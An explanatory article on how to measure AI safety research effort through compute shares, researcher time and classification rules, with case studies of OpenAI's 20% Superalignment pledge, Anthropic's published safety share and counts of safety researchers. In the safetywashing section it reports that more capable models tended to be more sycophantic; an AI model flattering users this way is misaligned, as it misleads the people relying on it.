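# How to measure the effort that goes into AI safety research: compute, researcher time and design work

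## What a measure of research effort measures

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Capability research is meant to make them able to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost. Many AI companies do both, often on the same chips and sometimes with the same people, which raises the question of how they divide their effort between the two.

Companies want to measure safety research effort to know whether it is keeping up with their models. Regulators need figures before they can set reporting duties or minimum levels, and funders want to see where another grant or hire would add most. Critics want to compare a company's stated priorities with its spending. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) address companies, governments and outside researchers in turn. They study how far AI systems are taking over AI research,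 but several of the metrics they propose also bear on safety effort: the number of researchers, how those researchers spend their time, how a company distributes its compute (the computing work that AI chips do), and how it divides its research spending between machines and people. They warn that no single metric is enough.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The inputs to research are compute, working time and money. Its outputs are papers, tools and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do). If safety research goes well, the outcome is lower risk. Most figures on safety effort measure inputs, partly because a company can use its payroll and log the jobs that run on its chips, whereas nobody has a record of the accidents that were avoided.

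Statisticians who study research in general have long faced the same difficulty. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has published guidelines for counting research and development (R&D) since 1963. The current edition, the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), says that research outputs are hard to measure because they can take years to appear and may turn up far from the people who did the work. The statistics therefore measure spending and staff. A failed project still counts as research if someone records the negative result so that others can use it.

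An input measure records the effort that goes into research, not whether the research succeeds. Suppose one safety team finds a method that every developer adopts, and another with the same budget spends its year on an approach that fails. Both add the same amount to the total. If a team learns to run its experiments on half the compute, its measured effort falls even though it produces the same results.

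### Amounts and shares

Suppose a company uses 1 million chip-hours for research in one year and gives 5% of them, or 50,000, to safety. The next year, its research total grows to 4 million. If the safety share stays at 5%, safety research gets 200,000 chip-hours, four times as many as before. If the share drops to 3%, safety research still gets 120,000. A critic could then report that the company had cut the safety share by two-fifths while the company reported that it had more than doubled its safety compute, and both would be correct.

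The amount is the share multiplied by the total, so it rises whenever the total grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. In this example, safety research would lose compute only if its share fell below 1.25%.

Whether the amount of safety research or its share matters more depends on how safety problems grow. If learning to read a model's internal computations takes a roughly fixed quantity of work, the amount matters more, and a falling share is no cause for alarm. If every gain in capability brings new safety problems, safety research that grows more slowly than capability research may be falling behind, and the share is the better warning. Safety problems probably differ in this respect, which is a reason to ask for both figures.

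A share also needs a stated total. The company's first 50,000 chip-hours were 5% of its research compute. If the company used another 4 million chip-hours to serve paying customers, those 50,000 were 1% of all the compute it used.

### Units of compute and of labour

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers often publish no count, so outsiders estimate one. For the training of a language model the usual estimate is

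operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. (Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.) Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study of AI safety tests, used this formula where they had no published count. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

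Compute can also be measured in chip-hours or dollars. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, it completes 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, and the same training run takes about 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $8.75 million. A team's share of compute can differ depending on which of the three units is used. A safety team that gets the company's older, slower chips may have a tenth of the chip-hours but a much smaller share of the operations. Reserving a chip and leaving it idle adds to a team's chip-hours and costs but not to its FLOP.

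The standard unit for labour is the full-time equivalent (FTE). The OECD defines it as the working hours a person or group actually spends on R&D in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. An employee who spends 30% of a full-time year on research counts as 0.3 FTE. Someone on a 40% contract who spends 60% of that time on research and works for only half the year counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE. Nobody can count for more than 1 FTE, even if they work overtime. A headcount counts each of these people as 1. The OECD asks for both figures but treats the FTE as the main one, because a headcount overstates the effort when research is only a small part of people's work.

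Research personnel include researchers, technicians, and the managers and clerical staff who serve the research directly. An accountant who manages one research team's budget counts, but the general accounting department's work for research is recorded only as a cost. Similarly, an engineer who works alongside a safety team and keeps its experiments running belongs in the team's FTE, while the group that runs the whole company's data centres does not.

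The OECD defines R&D expenditure as current costs, such as wages, plus capital costs, such as buildings and equipment, for research done inside the organisation, whoever pays for it. A company's R&D expenditure will therefore jump in the year it buys research chips, but stay steady if it rents them.

These definitions cover how to count research but not how to tell which research is about safety, because the OECD's list of research fields doesn't divide computer and information sciences any further.

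### Where safety research ends and capability research begins

Any measure of safety effort, whatever its unit, depends on a rule for which work counts as safety research. The rule can classify work by the researcher's aim, the team doing it, its content or its effect.

The definitions that describe safety and capability research as "meant to" do something classify it by aim. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They contrast this with a habit in the field of reserving the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Work on bias in a hiring tool counts as safety research under their definition but not under the narrower one. Official statistics also rely on purpose. The OECD counts a pilot plant as R&D as long as its primary purpose is research,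 even if the operator sells what it makes. But aims are easy to declare, and Ren and colleagues point out that companies gain good publicity, and academics gain grants, when they describe capability work as safety work.

Sorting by team is much easier, because the organisation chart and the chip accounts already exist. But a reorganisation can change the figure without changing anyone's work, and the figure leaves out safety research by people outside the safety team. Ren and colleagues describe the opposite error as "safety by association", in which readers accept a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it, even though they would consider it ordinary capability work if others had written it.

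A rule based on content uses a list of topics, such as robustness to attack or the honesty of models. It suits large collections of papers, which software can classify. But work on the same topic can differ widely in how closely it is related to capability. For example, Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right) across language models. The root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1% with the models' accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5%, so a developer could improve the Brier score just by building a more accurate model.

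Research can also be classified by its effect. It counts as safety research if it improves safety more than it improves everything else, which Ren and colleagues call differential progress. They tried to give this idea an empirical basis. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks (standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics) and extracted the one dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension captured 70.8% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

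Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for a test of ethical knowledge and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) correlated negatively with capability, at between −28% and −43% depending on the attack. The correlation for resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was −66.8%, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The paper calls the presentation of capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing".

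This 2024 result describes the models of that time, and later work has complicated it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety according to which organisation had built them. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation between capability and safety averaged near zero. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety scores merely measure capability, though the sample was small, and on one of the tests 11 of the 22 models tied for first place by refusing every harmful request. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, similarly found that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general capability gains would predict.

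So developers can apparently improve safety without improving capability, and tests can detect some of that improvement. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models consistently, while safety benchmarks with the same label did not. A rule based on effect would therefore give different answers depending on which test the bookkeeper chose. Some topics also lack suitable tests. Ren and colleagues left out research on making models' inner workings transparent because it had no well-established benchmarks. Finally, a company has to assign a chip-hour to an account when it uses the chip, but the effect of the research may be clear only years later, if ever.

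### Three hard cases

The four rules agree on easy examples but disagree on work that serves two purposes, work that studies danger without removing it, and work that protects people without being research.

| | By aim | By team | By content | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Depends on who does it and why | Follows the team | Safety, if "alignment" is on the list | Both |
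| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Safety | Usually safety | Unclear: it resembles a capability test | Indirect, through later decisions |
| Monitoring of deployed models | Safety, but not research | Counts if the safety team runs it | A safety topic, but not research | Less harm, but not research |

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The method made chatbots less likely to produce abuse and also much better at following instructions, which is a large part of why people pay for them. A safety researcher and a product engineer could run the same code for different reasons. Ren and colleagues are highly critical of this case. They found that two popular measures of how well models satisfy human preferences had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capability, and they note that people prefer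 smarter assistants. But those correlations come from comparing different models. To apply a rule based on effect, we would need to know how much harm the training prevents in a single model whose general ability stays the same. Developers use such training on the models they sell, so counting all of it as safety research could swamp the rest of the total, though excluding it would leave out real safety gains. It seems most honest to report it on a separate line.

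A dangerous-capability evaluation might test whether a model knows enough to help someone make a biological weapon. Its aim is clearly safety, but its content is harder to classify because a test of hazardous biology looks much like any other biology exam. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also makes it useful for doing harm. Running the test doesn't make the model any less dangerous. Any benefit comes later, if the developer delays a release or adds a safeguard because of the result, so a rule that looks only for changes in the model would give the evaluation no credit. Designing a new evaluation is research, but running it on each new model probably is not once it has become a standard check, because the OECD excludes routine tests from R&D "even if undertaken by R&D personnel".

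The same distinction applies to the third case, monitoring deployed models. Companies scan conversations for signs of misuse or malfunction, often using a second model to check the first one's output. This may prevent more harm than a good deal of research does, but the OECD treats recording daily temperatures as standard procedure and only investigating new ways to measure temperature as R&D. Similarly, running a detector every day is an operation, while building a better one or studying a new kind of failure it reveals is research.

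Counting monitoring as safety research can make a large difference, because the compute used for monitoring grows with the number of customers. Suppose a company uses 1 million chip-hours a year to serve customers and 10,000 for safety research. If monitoring adds 2% to the compute used to serve customers, it takes 20,000 chip-hours. Counting it as safety research would triple the reported effort, from 10,000 to 30,000 chip-hours, even if the company ran no more experiments.

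## The share of compute

The compute share is a fraction:

compute share = compute used for safety research ÷ total compute over the same period.

A percentage means little until we know which work is in the numerator, which total is in the denominator, and which period both cover. The numerator could include only the experiments that safety researchers run, or also the training that makes products safer and the monitoring of products in use. The denominator could be all of a company's compute, its research compute, or the compute it held on some past date.

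Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute this year, 600 for research and 400 to serve its customers. Last year it used 400 units in all. Out of this year's research compute, 24 units go to safety experiments and 30 to training the company's products to turn down dangerous requests. Out of the compute for customers, 12 units go to monitoring conversations for misuse. The company could then put its safety effort anywhere between 2.4% and 16.5%:

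| Numerator | Share of research compute (600) | Share of all compute (1,000) | Share of last year's compute (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety experiments (24) | 4% | 2.4% | 6% |
| Experiments and safety training (54) | 9% | 5.4% | 13.5% |
| Experiments, safety training and monitoring (66) | – | 6.6% | 16.5% |

One cell is empty because monitoring is part of the compute for customers, so it can't be a share of research compute. The right-hand column has the same flaw, because this year's safety work is not part of last year's compute. A company that grew fast enough could report a figure above 100%. A past total is still useful because the company knows how large it is, whereas a company that promises a fifth of the compute it will have in four years doesn't know how much it is committing.

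The period measured matters because total research compute varies from week to week. If safety experiments use 6 units every week, they make up 6% of research compute in a quiet week when the total is 100. In a week when a large training run pushes the total to 200, they make up 3%, even though the safety team did the same work. A figure for a whole year averages out these swings.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

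In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said nobody yet knew how to do this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. A few days later, the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received the promised compute.

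Kahn spoke to half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. They said that OpenAI reviews its compute budgets every quarter, and that researchers who need more between reviews can request "flex" compute. Superalignment's regular budget was far below the promised level, they said, and senior executives routinely refused its flex requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

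The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

Kahn's sources are anonymous, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to his questions. Leike's posts, published under his own name, support the claim of a shortage but do not give its size. Kahn does not report how much compute the team received, only that his sources agreed it was never close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

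Later in 2024, several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to give 20% of its compute to safety research. OpenAI replied by letter that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one team, and that the company was still upholding it.

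In the original announcement, OpenAI called the new team its main bet but said it expected many teams to contribute, which gives this account some support. Still, the letter loosened two terms of the pledge. In 2023 the compute was for superintelligence alignment, meaning research on how to make systems more intelligent than humans do what people intend. In the letter it was for AI safety, which could also include making current products harder to misuse. The letter also changed "four years" to "multi-year". The pledge still covered a share of only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That limit was easy to miss, and the senators left it out when they asked about 20% of the company's computing resources.

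### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth.

The first two readings differ in what "compute" means. If OpenAI was promising a fifth of its chips, the team could use those chips for all four years. If it was promising a fixed amount of computing work, equal to a fifth of one year's supply, the team would have to spread that amount over the four years, with a quarter of it available each year.

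We can see how far the readings differ with some invented numbers. Suppose OpenAI's compute was 100 units a year at the time of the pledge and grew 2.5 times each year, so that the totals for the four years were 100, 250, 625 and 1,562.5 units. The table gives the team's share of each year's total, and adds the reading that the senators seem to have had in mind:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
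|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 507.5 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 20 |

The top row comes to 25 times as much compute as either of the bottom two. If the promise was for a fixed amount, even the more generous reading, 20 units every year, would leave safety research with little more than 1% of the company's compute by the end of the period. OpenAI could also have given the team nothing for three years and then all 20 units in the fourth, which would have been 1.3% of that year's total.

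A faster rate of growth would shrink the shares further. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it had spent in the same quarter of 2025. If OpenAI's compute had quadrupled every year, 20 units would have been 20%, 5%, 1.25% and 0.3% of the total in successive years. (Spending and computing work are different things, and Gan treats this as a fast case.)

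"Secured" is also ambiguous, because AI companies sign contracts for chips long before they use them. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company had minimum purchase commitments of about $265.6 billion at the end of June, while its compute bill for the previous six months was $8.95 billion. Anthropic has made no pledge like OpenAI's. If it had pledged 20% of its secured compute that June, the pledge could have been worth about $53 billion based on the contracts, or about $3.6 billion based on a year's use at the rate of those six months.

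Kahn's sources make a good case that during its ten months, Superalignment did not get the compute it had reason to expect. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its pledge as worded, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams' work may count. But the pledge is hard to break only because it sets no schedule and doesn't say how to count the compute. A research team can't plan experiments around compute that may not arrive until the fourth year, and outsiders can't check the pledge because they don't know how much compute OpenAI started with or how much it has used since.

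### How companies divide their compute

Outsiders know more about how AI companies split their compute between research and customers than about how they split research compute between safety and capability. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the technology, has estimated the split between research and customers for several years, and Gan collects some of its figures. OpenAI put about three quarters of its 2024 compute spending into research and development, according to an estimate by Epoch's Josh You, and most of its compute that year went to experiments. For 2025, Epoch estimates the research and development share at about half for OpenAI and about 60% for Anthropic.

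These figures affect any safety share that uses research compute as its denominator, though they don't measure safety work directly. Suppose OpenAI had given safety 2% of all its compute in both years. As a share of research compute, that would have been 2.7% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. The company could have announced that its safety share had risen by about half when only its customers' use of compute had changed.

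Tom's Hardware used the company's own figures from Anthropic's filing to compare compute spending in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The total rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. The share spent on serving paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%, although the amount spent on them more than doubled. Free access to Claude took an estimated 7% at most in the 2026 period. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, up from about 51% in the 2025 period.

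The filing also provides a rough check on Epoch's estimates. Gan calculates from it that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending over the whole of 2025. The remaining 62% or more covers free users and internal use as well as research, so Epoch's figure of about 60% for research looks plausible.

This breakdown has no line for safety. In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs to research, model development, customers and internal use as needed, and says it plans and assesses this pool as a whole, not workload by workload. A company that works this way can state its total compute bill exactly, but it has to label its past jobs before it can say how much of the bill was for safety.

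### A published safety share

Anthropic did some of that labelling in 2026. Its September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much of its AI research AI systems carry out, how well the company oversees them, and how it allocates compute. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni reported for Reuters that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research during one week in July went to safety work. For the research that AI systems carried out, the share was 12%.

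This is a much better figure than OpenAI's pledge, because it comes with a denominator and a period. It describes compute that the company had already used, too, so there is no schedule to argue about. We can convert it into a share of all compute with a simple rule:

share of all compute = share of research compute × research's share of all compute.

On the lower estimate from the filing, research took at most about 66% of Anthropic's compute. If it took that much, safety research got about 4% of the total. The true figure could be somewhat different, because the 66% covers the first half of the year, not July, and includes internal use that may not be research.

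The 12% is a share of a smaller total than the 6%, so the two figures don't form a range. If the larger total includes AI systems' own research, that research used at most half of the research compute, because 12% of anything over half would be more than 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research compute was 4%.

The numerator is less certain. Gan notes that the 6% relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and that week may not have been typical. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because, when work served safety and capability equally, it counted the compute as capability compute. If, for example, another 10% of research compute served both purposes equally, the safety share would be 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if the company split that compute evenly, and 16% if it counted all of it as safety.

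Like Anthropic, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count doubtful cases as capability research, but for a different purpose. They want a definition that governments or companies could use to limit the compute that goes into making AI more capable, and they would rather label harmless work as capability research than let capability research escape the limit. They consider counting everything an AI company does as capability work, which would be simple and impossible to evade, but reject this partly because companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety. Their caution makes sense for a limit on capability research, but it would bias a measure of safety effort, because every doubtful case counted as capability research lowers the safety share.

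Anthropic warned that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company suggested that other AI companies publish comparable figures, though they have no standard method for producing them. It also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measurements.

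A company's figures can be misreported even when it supplies the details. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". Anthropic had given the share of its research compute that went to safety work, not the share of all its compute that went to monitoring. If 6% of all Anthropic's compute had gone to safety research, the share of research compute would have been about 9%, rather than the 6% the company reported.

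### The case for measuring compute

The best reason to measure safety effort by compute, despite these difficulties, is that chips are scarce and companies have other profitable uses for them. A company that gives chips to safety research has to withhold them from something else, which it doesn't have to do when it merely praises the research. Anthropic states in its filing that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it could supply. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion in revenue, or nearly $7 for every dollar of serving costs. In the first half of 2025 it took in about $1.14 per dollar. These are averages, and the next customer might have paid less, but they suggest that a chip running safety experiments in 2026 cost Anthropic far more in lost sales than the same chip would have in 2025.

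Gan uses this kind of reasoning to infer Anthropic's priorities. The company calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and keeps most of its compute for research even though customers are waiting, so Gan concludes that it values an extra unit of research compute more than the revenue it would earn. We could draw a similar conclusion about safety research if we knew its share of compute. The refusals at OpenAI are informative for the same reason, because senior executives knew what the team was asking for and what else they could do with the chips, and they repeatedly chose the other uses.

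This inference assumes that the chips could have been used for other work. Anthropic calls its pool fungible, but it also warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated equipment that doesn't suit its new needs. If a safety team runs its experiments on chips nobody else wants, the company gives up very little, even if the team's share of chip-hours is sizeable.

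Another advantage of compute is that companies already keep records of it, because they pay for it by the hour or by contract and their systems assign each job to particular chips. Outsiders also hold records. Gan cites research showing that compute is detectable and quantifiable, and that cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity, can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. A company would find it hard to claim more chip-hours than its suppliers had delivered. It would also struggle to overstate the share of one use without understating another's, because the shares have to add up to 100%.

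A company can mislabel a real job much more easily than it can fake its total compute. If it were under pressure to show a larger safety share, it could record a capability experiment as safety research, and neither the chip's records nor the supplier's bill would contradict it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how companies could log every job with its chip-hours, type of chip, user, model and data. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic version of this log, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough for their example, in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. If they mean 6% of all compute, though, the error would be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share. It would therefore be reasonably hard for a company to fake a drastic cut in capability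 research, but much easier to exaggerate a small safety share.

A safety share is also more informative when the company reports where the compute came from. Gan's model of an AI company assumes that 50% of compute initially goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If the company raises safety research to 14.8% by taking compute only from customers, their share falls to 35.2% and capability research continues at full speed. If it raises safety research to 14.3% and leaves the customers' share unchanged, capability research drops to 40.7% and the model's most advanced stage arrives more than a month later. The two safety shares are almost equal, but the company gives up sales in the first case and slows its own progress in the second.

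## Researcher time and headcount

Researcher time, like compute, can be expressed as a share. The time share divides the full-time equivalents (FTE) that go into safety research by those that go into all research:

time share = researcher time spent on safety research ÷ all researcher time.

Suppose a company has 100 full-time researchers. A safety team of five works only on safety, and ten other researchers each give it a fifth of their time. The team supplies 5 full-time equivalents (FTE) and the other ten supply 2, so safety gets 7% of the company's research time. Counting only the safety team would give 5%, and counting everyone who does any safety research would give 15%. If the ten cut their safety work to a tenth of their time, the headcount would stay at 15 but the total would drop to 6 FTE.

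A company can ask its researchers how they divide their time. Outsiders mostly see names and job titles, so they count people and then guess how much of each person's time to treat as safety research.

### Estimates of the size of the field

Stephen McAleese has published two counts of the whole field on LessWrong and the EA Forum, forums used by many AI safety researchers. For the first, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed organisations and estimated the FTE at each. He trusted staff pages most, followed by what people at the organisation told him, author lists on its publications, and LinkedIn. He included only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded research on bias or self-driving cars. He defined technical work as machine learning and theory, and non-technical work as governance, policy and studies of the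 field itself.

McAleese estimated that there were 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100. His range for the total of 363 was 140 to 761, which he got by adding up the lower bounds for all the organisations, and then the upper bounds. This exaggerates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, because an overcount at one organisation would tend to cancel an undercount at another. But errors such as missing organisations don't cancel, and he thought he had probably missed some. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had estimated the total for the same year at about 300, with a range of 100 to 1,500.

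The second count, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates about 600 FTE for technical work and 500 for non-technical work. He found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. The technical total covers 67 active organisations. The largest, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has 50 FTE, and more than half have five or fewer. McAleese gave no range for either total.

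He estimated that technical staff had grown by 21% a year, which would double the field in a little over three and a half years. The 2022 estimate was 28%, but the difference doesn't show that growth slowed, because he changed the method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from zero since its founding. In 2025 he gave each one its current size for every year of its existence, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This puts too many people in the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. The technical totals of 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year, but part of that increase comes from the 2025 list being more complete. It includes 20 FTE at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which was founded in 2018 but is missing from the 2022 list.

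The apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work is even harder to interpret. McAleese listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, as having 4 researchers in 2022 and 25 FTE in 2025. A member of the centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would reduce the 2025 figure to about 6. The non-technical list also includes 50 FTE at the European AI Office, which is a regulator, and about 80 at groups that McAleese classes as advocacy organisations. Not all of these people are researchers, though many may do useful safety work.

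The technical list, by contrast, probably undercounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is listed at 10 FTE, put the true number at about 18. He also said that Chinese groups were missing and that the post measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed that he was using this number as a proxy for the size of the field. His count would exclude someone who splits their time between alignment methods and ordinary model testing, so the ten part-timers in the example above would add nothing to it.

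Calculating safety's share of researcher time across the whole field also requires a count of capability researchers. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put their number above 100,000 in 2022, which would make McAleese's 277 technical safety researchers less than 0.3% of the total. McAleese, who would count only people who push the state of the art forward, thought Todd's figure much too high. If there were 10,000 such people, the safety share would be 2.7%. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has tried to define AI development work more precisely. It trained software to identify such jobs in US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and used employee profiles to estimate the size of the workforce. But its definition includes people who deploy AI systems, so its total would be too large to use in calculating a share of research time.

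### The dispute over academic work

In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a forum discussion from 2024, McAleese suspected that safety work at universities had grown faster than the new organisations, so the true number of people working on AI safety could be much higher than his estimate. Some researchers argue that academics who have never thought of themselves as working on AI safety contribute about as much as the dedicated field does. For instance, these academics work on making models robust to unusual inputs or on explaining how a model reaches its answers, and some of their results may help with the risks of advanced AI.

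The estimate behind this argument starts with all academic AI researchers, leaves out those whom the count of safety organisations already covers, and works out what share of the remaining work is relevant:

relevant share = (C × a + S) × b.

C is the share of academic AI work that goes to capabilities, and a is the fraction of that work that also makes today's systems safer. S is the share that goes directly to the safety of today's systems, and b is the fraction of all this safety work, direct and indirect, that carries over to much more advanced AI. The last step is to apply a discount, because work done for another purpose is likely to be less useful per hour.

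For example, if there are 90,000 academics, and C is 90%, a is 5%, S is 5% and b is 20%, the relevant share is 1.9%, or 1,710 people. Even if an hour of their work is worth only a fifth as much as an hour of dedicated safety research, they add the equivalent of 342 dedicated researchers, more than half of McAleese's technical total for 2025.

The result depends heavily on the discount. At 10% the academics would add 1,539 researchers, and at 98% they would add 34. Nobody has measured the discount, and the other fractions are guesses too. The calculation makes a good case that academics contribute something, but it can't show how much.

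Critics also object to using any discount. They argue that the central problems of controlling very capable AI need sustained attention from people who are trying to solve them, and that work aimed at something else rarely helps. A discount implies that enough unfocused research, say five hours, can replace one hour of focused research. But if safety requires solving two separate problems and academics work on only one, adding more academics will not make up for neglect of the other.

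Defenders of the academic estimate reply that basic advances often come from people who are free to follow their own questions, and that universities have experienced supervisors, whom the dedicated field lacks. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the point about neglected problems. The two sides also count different things, since McAleese includes work that aims at safety, while the academic estimate includes work that helps safety, whatever its aim. It seems better to report dedicated and adjacent work on separate lines than to add them together. Almost every field gets some help from its neighbours, so a comparison between AI safety and, say, research on ageing would be unfair if only one of them got credit for work done for other reasons.

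### Safety staff at the large companies

AI companies publish little about how many of their staff work on safety. When the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked for staff figures, the companies declined to give any. She turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. She reported the results in a March 2026 column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai had identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Of the 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

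The 373 make up about 3.4% of the companies' 11,000 staff. This is not the share of research time spent on safety, because the 11,000 include people in sales, law and other jobs outside research. If half of them were researchers, the figure would be 6.8%. Glass.ai searched widely, so the 373 also include people who are not safety researchers in the usual sense, such as security staff, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. The count may also miss some people, because public profiles are incomplete and someone who gives safety a fifth of their time is unlikely to mention it on LinkedIn.

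OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. An undercount is plausible given how Glass.ai collected its data, but only Anthropic can show how large it is.

McAleese's figures for the same companies are much lower:

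| Company | McAleese, 2022 (technical) | McAleese, 2025 (technical) | Glass.ai, 2026 (all safety roles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 | – |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 | – |

Glass.ai used a broader definition of safety staff, which probably explains most of the apparent tripling at Anthropic between September 2025 and March 2026. Replacing McAleese's 85 FTE for the three companies with Glass.ai's 373, which includes xAI, would also raise his technical total for the whole field by almost half.

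The best-known figures on departures come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By August about 16 were left. Those who had gone included John Schulman, a co-founder. OpenAI defended its safety record in response but did not offer another count. Kokotajlo's figure of 16 is close to McAleese's estimate of 15 for the following year, though neither includes everyone who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products.

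Counting staff by team would have given zero for the disbanded Superalignment team, although Goldman reports that some of its members had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

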